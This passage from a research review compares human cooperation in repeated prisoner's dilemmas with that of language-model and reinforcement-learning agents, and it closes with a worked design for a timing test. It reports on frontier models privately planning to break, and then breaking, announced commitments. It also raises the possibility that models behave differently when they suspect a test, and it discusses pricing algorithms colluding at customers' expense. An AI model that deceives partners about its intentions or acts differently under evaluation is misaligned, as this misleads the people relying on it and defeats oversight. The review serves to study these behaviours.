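The records of the models that cooperated 100% of the time contained no defections, so we can't tell from them whether these models are forgiving. Researchers would have to introduce a defection to find out how the models respond.

History length also complicates comparisons of timing schemes. If agents see the full record of a match, by the last step they have seven past steps to read on an eight-step grid and 59 on a 60-step grid. If GPT-OSS-20B cooperated less on the finer grid, the cause might be the longer record rather than the shorter lag. Tewolde and colleagues found that history length made little difference under repetition, but they compared only histories of two, three and four rounds.

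### Ignoring small gains

Friedman and Oprea attributed cooperation near the end of a match to people's willingness to ignore gains of about half a cent. No study appears to have measured how small a gain must be before a language model ignores it, so any claim that models also ignore such small gains is an inference.

Such a measurement would be difficult because the size of the payoff numbers affects how much models cooperate. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ran 10,000 prisoner's dilemma matches with five commercial models. They multiplied all the payoffs in a match by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Cooperation changed substantially, often in opposite directions for different models. When no payoff exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more if their prompt called them selfish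 than if it called them cooperative.

In a timing test, the most a player can lose by never defecting first might be 0.12 points. If the designer multiplies the payoffs by 100, the same loss appears in the prompt as 12 points. A model might respond to the larger number even though the choice is the same. Testing each lag at several payoff scales would show whether the scale affects the result.

Agents may also cooperate near the end for reasons unrelated to how little they would gain by defecting. Under Huynh and colleagues' original prompt, the four models that contributed at zero risk gave up between 18 and 37 of their 40 units, although contributing brought them no benefit. If an agent like this cooperates in the last second of a match, it may simply be cooperating by default.

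### Learning from experience

People needed about a dozen matches to settle into the high cooperation that Friedman and Oprea reported. None of the language-model experiments described here tests whether models learn this way. Anwar and Georgalos, for example, reset GPT-5.2 before every match, so only the people could learn from earlier ones.

Some evidence suggests that models' behaviour develops differently from people's within a match. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared twelve open models with published human results. In the first round of a public-goods game, eight of the eleven models with enough data contributed about as much as people do. By the tenth round, none did. People's contributions usually decline, but only one model's did, while seven models contributed more than at the start. In a ten-round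 prisoner's dilemma, people typically cooperate 20–50% of the time. Ten of the models cooperated at least 73% of the time, and the other two at most 7%. A simple learning rule that repeats actions that have brought rewards cooperated 42% of the time.

These were small models that run on a single consumer graphics card, so larger ones may behave differently.

Populations of agents can change even if no agent learns, because users may switch to models that earn more. In Tewolde and colleagues' simulation, this kind of selection raised the benefit of repetition from 59% to 99%. Huynh and colleagues found that selection can also make a group worse off. In their simulation of a single group of six, it favoured the model that contributed least relative to its partners. At 90% risk, the selected groups filled the pool 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of models chosen at random.

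### Promises and conversation

In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, people cooperated more with a language model when they could chat with it first. Of the 234 participants, 180 played with GPT-5.2 and the rest with another person. Those who played with GPT-5.2 cooperated 49% of the time without chat, 84% with a chat before each match, and 85% with a chat before every round.

The extra chats barely increased cooperation between GPT-5.2 agents, whereas Dvorak and Fehrler found that they increased cooperation between people. The agents usually cooperated from the start and rarely defected first, so there were few breakdowns in cooperation for further chats to repair. The signals Dvorak and Fehrler's participants received about each other's actions were also sometimes wrong, which gave them more to discuss.

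Participants who could chat before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, though the gap was no longer statistically significant in the last three matches. The comparison is imperfect because chats with GPT-5.2 could last 120 seconds and those between people only 40. The GPT-5.2 sessions with chat also took place at a different university from the sessions without chat, but that is unlikely to explain the 35-point difference between them.

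In this experiment, GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation about as often without chat as with it, so the change in opening moves came from the people. The result therefore doesn't show that chat makes language models more cooperative. A similar test with two language models could give a very different result, particularly if both already cooperate without chat.

Promises were more reliable than threats. In the chats with GPT-5.2, speakers who promised to cooperate as long as their partner cooperated kept their word 94–98% of the time. When a partner defected, speakers who had threatened to punish defection followed through only half the time. These figures include messages from both the people and the model.

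Language models don't always keep their promises to each other. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three frontier models to write a private plan, announce an action publicly and then act. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and almost never do what it announced in another. In the games with the most deception, the models' private plans already included breaking over 90% of the announcements they went on to break. Some models treated announcements as binding and others didn't, which led to unequal earnings from the first round. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found that frontier models also readily broke public promises for their own benefit in one-shot games.

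Enforcement may therefore matter more for these models than the chance to talk. The most effective mechanism in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment was contracts, which attach payments to actions instead of relying on trust. Fast reactions helped groups of people enforce promises in Oprea, Charness and Friedman's experiment, but it is unknown whether they would help language models do the same.

### Famous games and suspected tests

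Language models learn from text written by people, including reports of experiments like these, so they might reproduce human behaviour without sharing its causes. Bin Tareaf's results support this only for opening moves. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) put models in the positions of people in an earlier network experiment and also found that groups can cooperate to a similar degree even when the individuals in them behave differently.

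Models can reproduce a well-known human result even when the payoffs don't reward it. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs of the ten-round prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating was always the better choice. Qwen3-32B cooperated in the first nine rounds of every match but defected in 32% of last rounds. Defecting in the last round is a familiar human pattern, but here it only lowered the model's score. In a timing test, a late defection could likewise come from the model's memory of that pattern rather than from the incentive.

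The names of the actions can also determine the result. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed the wording of the prisoner's dilemma step by step and tried six new dilemmas with random payoffs. The models answered without reasoning first.

| Version | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game, actions called Cooperate and Defect | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
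| Unnamed game, same action names | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unnamed game, actions called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |
| Six new dilemmas, actions called Circle and Square | 0–95% | 7–39% | 4–11% | 0–1% |

Removing the game's name didn't change how often the three larger models cooperated, but renaming the actions roughly halved their cooperation. When Llama-3-70B reasoned step by step in the named game, it went from always cooperating to almost always defecting. The new dilemmas had different payoffs as well as unfamiliar names, so the wording alone doesn't explain their low cooperation rates.

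Even with neutral names, a model may respond to the order of the actions or recognise the game. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two actions in the prompt, Qwen3-14B's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points. In tests with tic-tac-toe and other familiar board games, *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) found that models often identified a lightly disguised game from its rules, but recognition dropped sharply with heavier disguises. A test should therefore randomise the order and names of the actions, and include a version with an unfamiliar story and payoffs.

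No study appears to have tested whether models cooperate differently when they identify a task as a likely test. Recognising the prisoner's dilemma gives a model good evidence that it is being tested, since few real tasks come with a payoff table. If identifying a likely test makes models more cooperative, a model that scores high in the laboratory may cooperate less in real use.

### What to expect from a timing test

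The absolute speeds in the human experiments depend on human reflexes, so they shouldn't carry over to language models. The 90% cooperation rate shouldn't carry over either, because with the same payoffs and timing, some models always cooperate and others never do, and a new version of a model can behave in the opposite way to the old one. Bin Tareaf found that Qwen1.5-7B cooperated 7% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 100%. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also reports differences between providers and generations. Models that keep no memory between matches can't gain from experience as people did.

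The lag may affect models' incentives as it does people's, because the payoff arithmetic is the same for any player, but models might respond differently. People cooperated steadily less as the lag grew. A model that responds only to whether its partner can retaliate, and not to how soon, would cooperate equally on a ten-step and a 60-step grid and defect only in one-shot play. Testing at several lags could distinguish these patterns.

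The false-alarm problem may carry over too, even when agents see each other's actions perfectly. People sometimes defected briefly in the middle of a match, perhaps out of boredom. We have no reason to expect language models to get bored, but they usually choose their words partly at random, so they can defect by chance. If two cooperative agents each have a 1% chance of defecting at every step, at least one defection will occur in 15% of eight-step matches and 70% of 60-step matches. If the agents are slow to forgive, dividing a match into more steps could therefore reduce their cooperation, whereas it increased cooperation among people.

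## Which human findings hold for reinforcement-learning agents

A trained agent can respond to a defection at the next step, but only if it learned to do so during training. No published experiment appears to have used trained agents to repeat Friedman and Oprea's comparison of grids and continuous time. However, there is good evidence that timing changes what learning algorithms do, sometimes with the opposite effect to the one seen in people.

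### What time means to a trained agent

A trained agent's discount factor is the weight it gives to a reward one step away, however long that step lasts in game time. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) gives the rule of thumb that an agent with discount factor γ looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is about 100 steps when γ is 0.99.

With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent whose steps last one second looks about 100 seconds ahead. If the designer splits each second into ten steps so that the agent can react faster, but leaves the discount factor unchanged, the agent looks only 10 seconds ahead and is therefore much less patient.

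The remedy is to choose a discount factor per second and raise it to the power of the step length in seconds. For steps of a tenth of a second, a factor of 0.99 per second becomes 0.99 to the power 0.1, or about 0.999 per step, which restores the 100-second outlook. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis and Sutton, 2024) gives a similar example for a robot that acts every 30 milliseconds: a discount factor of 0.5 per second becomes about 0.98 per step. Rewards need scaling too, so with steps of a tenth of a second, a payoff of 10 points per second becomes 1 point per step.

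De Asis and Sutton also found a subtler problem with the usual formula, which gives the first reward full weight although it arrives one step after the action. If all steps are equally long, this changes every total by the same factor and affects no decision. If their length varies, as it might on a live clock, a reward that comes after a long delay counts for too much. They corrected this by discounting the first reward as well. In simulations of a robot arm with irregular steps, after they tuned both versions, the corrected one never did worse and sometimes did much better.

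### When retaliation deters a trained agent

Retaliation does little to deter an agent that heavily discounts future rewards. The condition derived earlier for cooperation under a grim trigger was δ ≥ (x − 10)/(x − y), where δ was the chance of another round. In a match with no fixed end, the agent's discount factor replaces δ. With x at 18 and y at 4, the threshold is 8/14, or 0.57. Discount factors of 0.99 and 0.999 are both far above it, so defecting lowers an agent's total discounted reward if the partner retaliates at the next step.

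If the partner takes k steps to respond, the defector earns x for all k of them, and the condition becomes

γ^k ≥ (x − 10)/(x − y).

The table shows the slowest response that would still deter defection.

| Steps per second | Discount factor per step | How far ahead the agent looks | Slowest response that deters defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 100 seconds | 56 seconds |
| 10 | 0.99 (not corrected) | 10 seconds | 5.6 seconds |
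| 10 | 0.999 (corrected) | 100 seconds | 56 seconds |

Suppose the partner needs ten seconds to respond to a defection. An agent trained at one step per second would lose by defecting, while an agent trained at ten steps per second with the same discount factor per step would gain. A researcher who saw more defection with the shorter steps might conclude that fast play makes trained agents selfish, when the cause was that the discount factor had not been adjusted for step length.

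The correction has limits. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, found that a simple learning algorithm stopped learning properly when the discount factor was very close to 1. De Asis and Sutton cite the related problem that each choice matters less as steps get shorter, which makes it harder for an algorithm to distinguish good actions from bad ones. With a 100-second outlook, steady cooperation is worth about 1,000 points. Defecting against a cooperator gains 8 points over one second but only 0.8 over a tenth of a second. An agent might therefore miss small gains that people choose to ignore and cooperate for longer, or it might fail to learn anything useful. Researchers have to check which of these happens for each algorithm.

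### Reacting is different from learning

Meeting the condition makes cooperation the best reply to a partner who retaliates, but it doesn't ensure that either agent learns to retaliate. People can change their minds mid-match, while most trained agents change their policy only between batches of play. To train agents for the public-goods game Clean Up in the SocialJax suite, Guo and colleagues ran 256 copies of the game in parallel for 1,000 steps each before every update. The policy therefore stayed fixed for 256,000 steps at a time, and training took about 1,170 such rounds.

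An agent betrayed at step 50 follows the same policy for the rest of the episode. It can retaliate at step 51 only if it learned to do so in training, which requires that it met defectors, could see what they did, and earned more when it retaliated.

### Dilemmas on a map

Researchers usually train cooperative agents in sequential social dilemmas, which are social dilemmas that play out over time on a map. Leibo and colleagues' Gathering is an early example. Melting Pot, a test suite first released in 2021, greatly expanded the range of these games. According to *Beyond the high score* (2025), it has more than 50 games for training and more than 250 test scenarios, each placing the agents among a "background population" of other players. Twenty-three teams entered a contest based on Melting Pot.

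SocialJax rebuilt nine such games to run on graphics processors. Guo and colleagues estimate that training for a billion steps of Coins, one of the simpler games, takes about 3 hours in SocialJax and at least 150 hours with Melting Pot's public code. Training agents separately at several different speeds used to take a very long time but is now practical.

Agents in SocialJax see an 11-by-11 window of the map around them. Guo and colleagues trained some on their own rewards and others on the group's total reward. The table shows the average return for five of the games, along with the behaviour counted as cooperation.

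| Game | Counted as cooperation | Return, own reward | Return, shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Picking up coins of one's own colour | 39 | 164 |
| Commons Harvest, open map | Apples left on the map | 67 | 420 |
| Clean Up | River tiles cleaned | 0 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | Gold mined together | 446 | 726 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | "Cooperate" tokens collected | 144 | 227 |

Fast reactions alone clearly did not produce good outcomes. These agents could act at every step of a long episode, yet those trained on their own rewards did much worse in every game. Large groups explain part of this, since Clean Up and Commons Harvest have seven players and people also struggle in groups of that size. But group size does not explain the result in Coins, which has only two players. In that game, a player earns 1 point for taking any coin, and the other player loses 2 points if the coin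 is their colour.

The agents trained on shared rewards did better because their rewards had changed, so their success isn't evidence that they learned to retaliate. In the open version of Commons Harvest, they tended to pick fewer apples when a defector was present, and a single defector seriously reduced everyone else's returns. Letting such agents react faster wouldn't make them harder to exploit.

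The cooperation measures can also be misleading. An agent that never picks an apple gets an excellent score for leaving apples on the map but earns no reward, so researchers should report returns as well.

Guo and colleagues checked that each game is a dilemma by mixing agents trained on shared rewards (cooperators) with agents trained on their individual rewards (defectors) and comparing the two groups' earnings as the mix changed. They looked for two incentives to defect. "Greed" means defectors earn more than cooperators when many others cooperate, and "fear" means they earn more when few do. Clean Up, Coop Mining and the Prisoner's Dilemma arena mainly showed greed. In the other six games, including Coins and Commons Harvest, an agent did best by cooperating if everyone else cooperated.

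A long reaction lag encourages defection by giving a defector more time to profit from cooperators. It can't have that effect if nobody profits from betraying a cooperative group, so games that show greed, where defectors do profit, are better suited to timing tests. Whether a game shows greed depends on the particular agents in the mix, and a designer should check again after changing the timing.

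The lag in a spatial game can also be much longer than one step. In the Prisoner's Dilemma arena, agents collect tokens, which determine the payoffs when two agents confront each other. After each encounter, both must stay still for 10 to 100 steps. That pause alone takes up 1% to 10% of a 1,000-step episode, and a betrayed agent still has to collect new tokens and find its opponent again.

The newest suite in this line tests language models instead of trained agents. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) hid some of the rules of Clean Up and Commons Harvest and gave teams of five agents five trials, each up to 400 steps long, to work out the hidden rules. The agents kept notes between trials, so they could learn without changes to the underlying model. Discovering the rules often raised their returns, but every team eventually exhausted the apples in Commons Harvest. The software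 waits for each agent at every step, and an agent that gives an invalid reply stays where it is, so the earlier warning about default actions also applies here.

### Pricing algorithms that move at different times

The clearest evidence on timing comes from simulated markets. Rival firms that keep prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense, which economists call collusion.

Most of these simulations use Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table estimating the long-run value of each action in each situation. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random, then updates the estimate for the action it took.

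In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) varied how often two pricing algorithms changed their prices at the same moment. Each algorithm updated its price at random times, and whenever one did, the other also updated with probability q, which ranged from 0 (never together) to 1 (always together). The researchers tested three versions that differed in what the algorithms could see.

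| What each algorithm sees | Always moving together | Never moving together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its rival | Collusion, if random experiments are rare | Almost none |
| Rival's average price since its own last update | Strong collusion, with punishment of price cuts | Little collusion, hardly any punishment |
| Rival's current price | Strong collusion, with punishment of price cuts | Still strong, with punishment |

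The algorithms that had no information about their rival's prices could not punish it, but they still colluded when both set prices at the same time. Suppose both are charging a low price. Their profits are poor, so their estimates of the profit from the low price fall. Their estimates for the high price don't change, because neither algorithm is trying it. Eventually the estimate for the low price drops below the estimate for the high price in both algorithms at about the same time, so both switch to the high price and profit. If they set prices at different times, one switches alone, loses customers to its rival and lowers its estimate for the high price.

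Conjeaud and colleagues showed the effect within a single run. They let two algorithms, each choosing between two prices, learn through 100,000 simultaneous updates, then made the updates independent. The algorithms kept returning to the high price before the change, but afterwards they drifted into charging the low price most of the time.

Independent timing seems to help people cooperate, whereas it undermined collusion between algorithms that couldn't observe each other's current prices. In Friedman and Oprea's experiment, people cooperated far more in continuous time, where either player could move alone, than when both had to move at the same fixed times. When one person switched to cooperation alone, the partner usually followed within about a second. An algorithm can't respond this way if it can't observe what its rival is doing. Once the algorithms could observe each other's current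 prices, collusion survived independent timing, which fits the human results much better.

However, the two experiments varied different things. Friedman and Oprea changed the reaction lag. In Conjeaud and colleagues' model, the average wait for a rival's next update, measured in a firm's own updates, is the same at every level of q. Their experiment therefore isolates the effect of moving at the same time, and does not show how trained agents respond to a longer lag.

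The word "asynchronous" can refer to agents' moves or to their learning, so a test report should say which. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) uses it for an algorithm that updates only the estimate for the action it took, even if both firms move at once. An algorithm that also updates its estimates for the prices it didn't choose ends up charging the lower price.

### Taking turns, and what a price cut reveals

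Klein had two Q-learning firms take turns setting prices, each seeing the other's current price. In the simplest version, they chose from seven prices with a discount factor of 0.95. After 500,000 periods, 667 of 1,000 runs had settled into collusion from which neither firm could gain by deviating, and 241 of these had reached the most profitable price for the pair. These results agree with Conjeaud and colleagues' finding for algorithms that see current prices.

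Klein then forced one firm to cut its price in those 241 runs. The rival responded with cuts, the first firm lost more than it had gained, and prices recovered after a few periods. This is good evidence that the algorithms had learned something like retaliation and forgiveness.

When the firms could choose among 25 prices instead of seven, they almost never reached a stable agreement. Prices fell gradually, jumped back up and fell again, though average profits stayed above the competitive level. In the Düsseldorf experiment, people also cooperated less when they had a finer range of actions. The causes may differ, since a Q-learning algorithm has many more estimates to learn when it has more actions.

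Klein suggests that forcing firms to update prices at the same time would prevent collusion if they can't respond to past prices, but Conjeaud and colleagues found collusion in that case. Klein assumes that collusion needs a threat of punishment, whereas the algorithms in the later study colluded without one. A high cooperation score therefore doesn't show that trained agents are deterring each other, since they may cooperate because their learning was synchronized.

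Forcing a defection can help tell these cases apart, but the test needs controls. Even an untrained algorithm changes its price after a rival's cut, so Conjeaud and colleagues compared trained algorithms' responses with those of algorithms that had barely begun to learn. They also cite Epivent and Lambin, who found that algorithms "punish" price rises as well as price cuts. A designer should therefore force an unusually cooperative move too. If the agent defects after both moves, it is reacting to any unexpected move rather than to betrayal.

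Algorithms may learn even genuine collusion too slowly for it to matter in practice. *Artificial Collusion*, an analysis of Q-learning, concludes that these algorithms learn to collude only over timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective. In Klein's settings, a firm with a discount factor of 0.95 looks about 20 periods ahead, but training took 500,000 periods. People's behavior in the Santa Cruz experiments stabilized after about a dozen one-minute matches.

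### Learning speed as a kind of timing

In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) studied how quickly agents learn relative to one another. Each of 2,500 simulated agents had one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperated and another after its partner defected. After playing all the others, each agent adjusted both probabilities in the direction that most increased its own payoff.

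Let r be the difference between a partner's two probabilities, which measures how strongly the partner reciprocates. Cooperating costs an agent c and gives the other player b. If the agent cooperates slightly more often, the partner's cooperation rises by r times as much. The agent therefore gains only if

br > c, or r > c/b.

In the main simulations, c/b was one half, so an agent benefited from cooperating only with partners who were at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after it cooperated than after it defected.

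When all agents learned at the same speed, the population ended in permanent defection. When their speeds varied widely, it reached generous tit-for-tat, in which agents return cooperation and forgive about half of all defections. In both cases, forgiveness collapsed early because most partners reciprocated too little. In the varied population, slow learners that had started as strong reciprocators remained so through the collapse, and cooperating with them eventually became worthwhile for the other agents.

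The agents in this model cared about their average payoff over an endless game, so they were as patient as possible, yet many still learned to defect. Patience and the ability to respond every round make cooperation possible, but whether agents reach it depends on how learning unfolds. Wolfe and Plotkin's result comes from a simple model of large populations. With only ten agents, outcomes were mixed, and random noise in learning could also lead a large population to cooperate. The result still suggests training agents at different learning rates to see whether the outcome changes, which few tests do.

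### A reflex that designers supplied

One model of trained agents reproduces a human benefit from real-time play, but its designers built in the crucial response. In *Modeling the Formation of Social Conventions from Embodied Real-Time Interactions*, Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2020) simulated a game in which two people who want to avoid each other choose between a good coffee shop and an average one. If both go to the same shop, neither earns anything. The game is a coordination problem, not a social dilemma. In one version, players committed to a shop at the start of each round, and in the other they could change course on the way.

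The table shows each pair's efficiency (the share of the available rewards it earned) when one shop was worth twice as much as the other.

| | Committed at the start | Free to change course |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Simulated agents | 0.45 | 0.86 |

The agents appeared to improve even more than people did in the real-time version, where Freire and colleagues also gave them a built-in reflex that steered them away from each other. The learning algorithm chose a destination only once per round, so it could not have learned to swerve. Agents with only the reflex or only the learning algorithm did much worse than agents with both. The experiment shows that a quick response can make real-time play more efficient, but not that agents would learn that response by themselves.

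### What training has to supply

The human findings in the table below depend on abilities that people bring to the laboratory or pick up during a session. Trained agents may have none of these abilities. The right-hand column contains inferences from the mechanisms described above, because no experiment has yet tested each condition on trained agents.

| Human finding | Expect it in trained agents only if |
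|---|---|
| Faster reactions increase cooperation | They see their partner's current action, look far enough ahead and have learned to retaliate |
| Cooperation lasts until just before a known end | They can observe the time left, and either don't detect the last small gain or have been trained to ignore it |
| Practice increases cooperation | They keep learning during the test, or carry a memory from match to match |
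| People forgive more when signals are noisy | They trained with similar noise |
| Doubts about a partner reduce cooperation | They trained with a mixture of partners |

Near the end of a match, agents that can't observe the time left may look more trustworthy than people only because they have no signal that the match is ending. A designer who wants to study how agents behave near the end should train one group with a visible clock and another without one.

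Imperfect learning could have an effect similar to people's tolerance of small losses. In Klein's main simulations, the algorithms' expected profits averaged about 3% less than the best reply to their rival would earn. In Friedman and Oprea's continuous-time game with x at 18 and y at 4, a patient player could lose at most 1.2% of the payoff for full cooperation. Learning errors of the size Klein found could hide the gain from a late defection, but they could just as easily lead an agent to defect too early.

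### Timing at training and at test

A report should describe the timing used in both training and testing. Timing in training determines which actions earn rewards and therefore what the agent learns, while timing in testing determines how well the finished policy works. An agent that learned to cooperate under one timing may behave strangely under another, even if cooperation would still be its best choice. Conjeaud and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Eschenbaum and others in which Q-learning algorithms stopped colluding outside the environment they were trained in.

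The simplest design trains one group of agents with a short lag and another with a long lag, then tests both groups at both lags. Suppose the short-lag group cooperates 80% of the time at the short lag but only 20% at the long lag. If the long-lag group cooperates 75% of the time at the long lag, cooperation is still worthwhile at that lag and the short-lag group was unprepared for it. If the long-lag group also cooperates only 20% of the time there, the incentive to defect is a more likely explanation.

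The participants in Santa Cruz had time to get used to a single timing scheme, so they are comparable only to agents tested at the lag they trained with.

Changing the lag in a spatial game by changing the length of a step also changes how fast agents move and how quickly resources grow. A designer who divides each step of Commons Harvest into ten must therefore cut an apple's chance of growing back from 2.5% per step to about 0.25%, and make agents move a tenth as far per step. It is usually easier to leave the steps alone and show agents each other's actions a few steps late.

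For both training and test, researchers should report:

- the length of a step and of an episode in game time
- the measured lag between a defection and the response
- what agents see of each other and of the time left
- whether they move together or separately
- which partners they face

The training record should include the discount factor, the learning rates and the amount of play between updates. The test record should indicate whether the agents were still learning, because if their policies change during the test, the results will mix the effect of the new timing with the effect of practice.

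## A worked test from design to verdict

This section works through an example test. Nobody appears to have run it, and its results are invented, but the design choices follow from the experiments described so far. The test is meant to show whether a language-model agent cooperates with a partner, and whether that depends on how quickly each can react to the other. The agent remembers nothing from one match to the next.

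### Twelve versions of one game

All versions use the prisoner's dilemma with x = 18 and y = 4, the only payoffs that Friedman and Oprea tried on several grids. A match lasts 60 seconds of game time, and two players who cooperate throughout earn 10 points each. The designer varies three things:

- **Reaction lag:** the match has 60, 8 or 2 steps, which gives lags of 1/60, 1/8 and 1/2.
- **Monitoring:** after each step, a report of the partner's action is either always right or wrong 5% of the time.
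- **Ending:** the match ends after exactly 60 seconds, as announced, or at a random time that averages 60 seconds.

Combining these gives 12 versions. Each step is worth an equal share of the points, so the number of steps doesn't change the stakes. When the end is random, the chance of another step is 59/60, 7/8 or 1/2, which keeps the expected length at 60 seconds.

The game pauses while agents think, and the computer picks the starting actions at random. The prompt tells each agent that only its own points matter. It lists past changes of action with their times, as Nishimoto and colleagues' prompts did, so that a 60-step match doesn't produce a much longer record than an eight-step one. The software hides earnings until the match ends, because they would reveal the partner's true action in the noisy versions.

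With a 5% error rate, two agents who always cooperate have a 99.8% chance of at least one false report on the 60-step grid, 56% on the eight-step grid and 19% on the two-step grid. To measure the effect of noise, the designer should therefore compare noisy and exact versions with the same lag.

*Software for continuous game experiments* (Pettit, Friedman and colleagues, 2014) describes a practical way to organise such a test. In the program, which Friedman and Oprea used, one spreadsheet row sets a match's length, payoffs and number of steps. In continuous time, the server logs each change of action, calculates how long the previous pair of actions lasted and credits both players. A similar log for AI agents would supply nearly all the measures below.

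### What people would do

With exact monitoring and a known end, the cutoff formula predicts median mutual cooperation of about 93% at a lag of 1/60, 47% at 1/8 and 0% at 1/2. These figures describe practised students and rest on strong assumptions, so they are a reference for comparing agents with people, not a pass mark.

More cooperation than the formula predicts isn't necessarily better. An agent that always cooperates in the two-step game may be ignoring its incentives, and cooperation between pricing agents can harm customers.

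A curve with a different shape doesn't prove that a test has gone wrong. Nishimoto and colleagues reproduced their models' fall and partial recovery with a simple simulated agent that played tit-for-tat 80–90% of the time and otherwise defected with a probability that rose with the delay.

The formula covers only three of the 12 versions. For random endings with exact monitoring, the grim-trigger condition is a rougher guide. With these payoffs, it requires at least a 57% chance of another step. The 60-step and eight-step grids meet that threshold, but the two-step grid does not, because its chance is 50%.

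### Choosing the partners

Copies of the agent are the easiest partners to arrange, and they play all 12 versions. But a match between copies can't show whether the agent responds to its partner or always cooperates. Testing only with copies can also miss how fragile cooperation is. In Huynh and colleagues' game, groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always filled the shared pool. When a Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, largely because Qwen3-235B usually contributed nothing in the last round.

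The agent should therefore also play other models, at least at all three lags with exact monitoring and a known end. These matches show whether cooperation continues with a partner that behaves differently. If it breaks down, either agent may be responsible, but using scripted partners removes that ambiguity.

| Scripted partner | What it does | What the designer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Cooperates until the agent defects, then defects for good | Whether the agent finds the best plan |
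| One defection | Defects for one step midway, then cooperates | How the agent reacts to a brief lapse |
| Repentance | Defects midway until the agent retaliates, then cooperates | Whether the agent accepts a return to cooperation |
| Late defection | Defects throughout the last quarter | Whether the agent protects itself late in a match |

The last three need at least eight steps. A single defection lasts 7.5 seconds on the eight-step grid but one second on the 60-step grid, so the designer should also test a 7.5-second defection on the 60-step grid. Otherwise, a milder response on that grid might only reflect the shorter defection.

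### What a known robot removes

The grim-trigger partner is most useful when the agent knows its strategy. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) ran this kind of test with people in *Facing the Grim Truth*. Each person played 24 matches of random length against a program that followed a grim trigger. The instructions explained the program's strategy, everyone had to pass a quiz, and the screen showed the program's next move before each choice.

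On the scale used here, x was 17.5 and y was 2.5. A player did best by always cooperating if the chance of another round was above 50%, and by always defecting if it was below.

This design removes uncertainty about the partner, leaves only one best plan where two people would have many equilibria, and gives players little reason to care about their partner's earnings. Among 100 students, first-round cooperation rose from 10% to 76% as the chance of another round rose from 10% to 70%. From earlier experiments, Duffy and colleagues estimate that cooperation among inexperienced players facing other people would have risen only from 46% to 56%.

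The students still made many errors, and only 2% made the best choice every time. Just over half cooperated at least once after they had defected, which can't increase their payoff against a program that defects permanently once its opponent defects. In a follow-up with longer matches, about 60% did so.

Many people also cooperated at first and then defected, apparently guessing that the match was about to end, even though the chance of that never changed. Students did this in 10% of matches in the first half of the session and 14% in the second. In a match between two people, an observer could easily mistake this kind of defection for distrust.

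A test designer can run the grim-trigger partner twice and explain its strategy to the agent in only one version. A difference in the agent's behavior between the two versions suggests how much doubt about the partner matters, although the explanation may also make the agent suspect a test. Errors that remain when the agent knows the strategy must have a cause other than this doubt. The table shows the best plan against this partner with exact monitoring.

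| Lag | Known end | Points | Random end | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/60 | Cooperate, then defect in the last step | 10.1 | Always cooperate | 10 |
| 1/8 | Cooperate, then defect in the last step | 11 | Always cooperate | 10 |
| 1/2 | Cooperate, then defect in the last step | 14 | Always defect | 11 |

Duffy and colleagues chose a grim trigger over tit-for-tat because it makes errors easier to identify. Returning to cooperation after a defection may be sensible against tit-for-tat, but it is always a mistake against a grim trigger.

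### Defining the measures

In the table below, a "break" is a defection that ends a spell of mutual cooperation. The human figures come from Friedman and Oprea's continuous-time matches unless otherwise noted.

| Measure | Formula | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation rate | Time both cooperate ÷ match length | Median 89%; 50% on eight steps |
| Time to first mutual cooperation | First moment both cooperate − start of match | Median 2.9 seconds, if the pair didn't start there |
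| Response time | Agent's switch to defection − partner's switch to defection | Median 0.62 seconds |
| Breaks repaired | Breaks followed by renewed mutual cooperation ÷ all breaks | 85%, excluding the last ten seconds |
| Last mutual cooperation | Last moment both cooperate ÷ match length | Median 97%; 62.5% on eight steps |
| Wrongful punishment | Defections after false reports ÷ false reports about a cooperating partner | Not measured |

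Researchers should report the distribution of the mutual cooperation rate as well as its median. When they report the time to first mutual cooperation, they should include pairs that never cooperate and record their time as "never". Leaving those pairs out would make an agent that rarely cooperates look quick to do so.

Breaks in the last two steps shouldn't count against an agent, because they leave too little time for a response and a repair. The two-step game therefore can't provide a repair rate. An agent that always defects would score 100% for wrongful punishment, so researchers should compare that rate with how often the agent defects after a correct report of cooperation.

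One more measure shows whether an agent responds to its partner at all. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a test of language models in games where interests partly conflict, defines reciprocation as

r = P(agent cooperates | partner just cooperated) − P(agent cooperates | partner just defected).

This is the same r that Wolfe and Plotkin used for their simulated learners. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for agents that always cooperate or always defect. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner cooperated and 5% after its partner defected, so r was 0.88. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 14% and 22%, so r was slightly negative. Researchers need partners that sometimes defect to estimate r, which is another reason to use scripted partners.

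### How many matches to run

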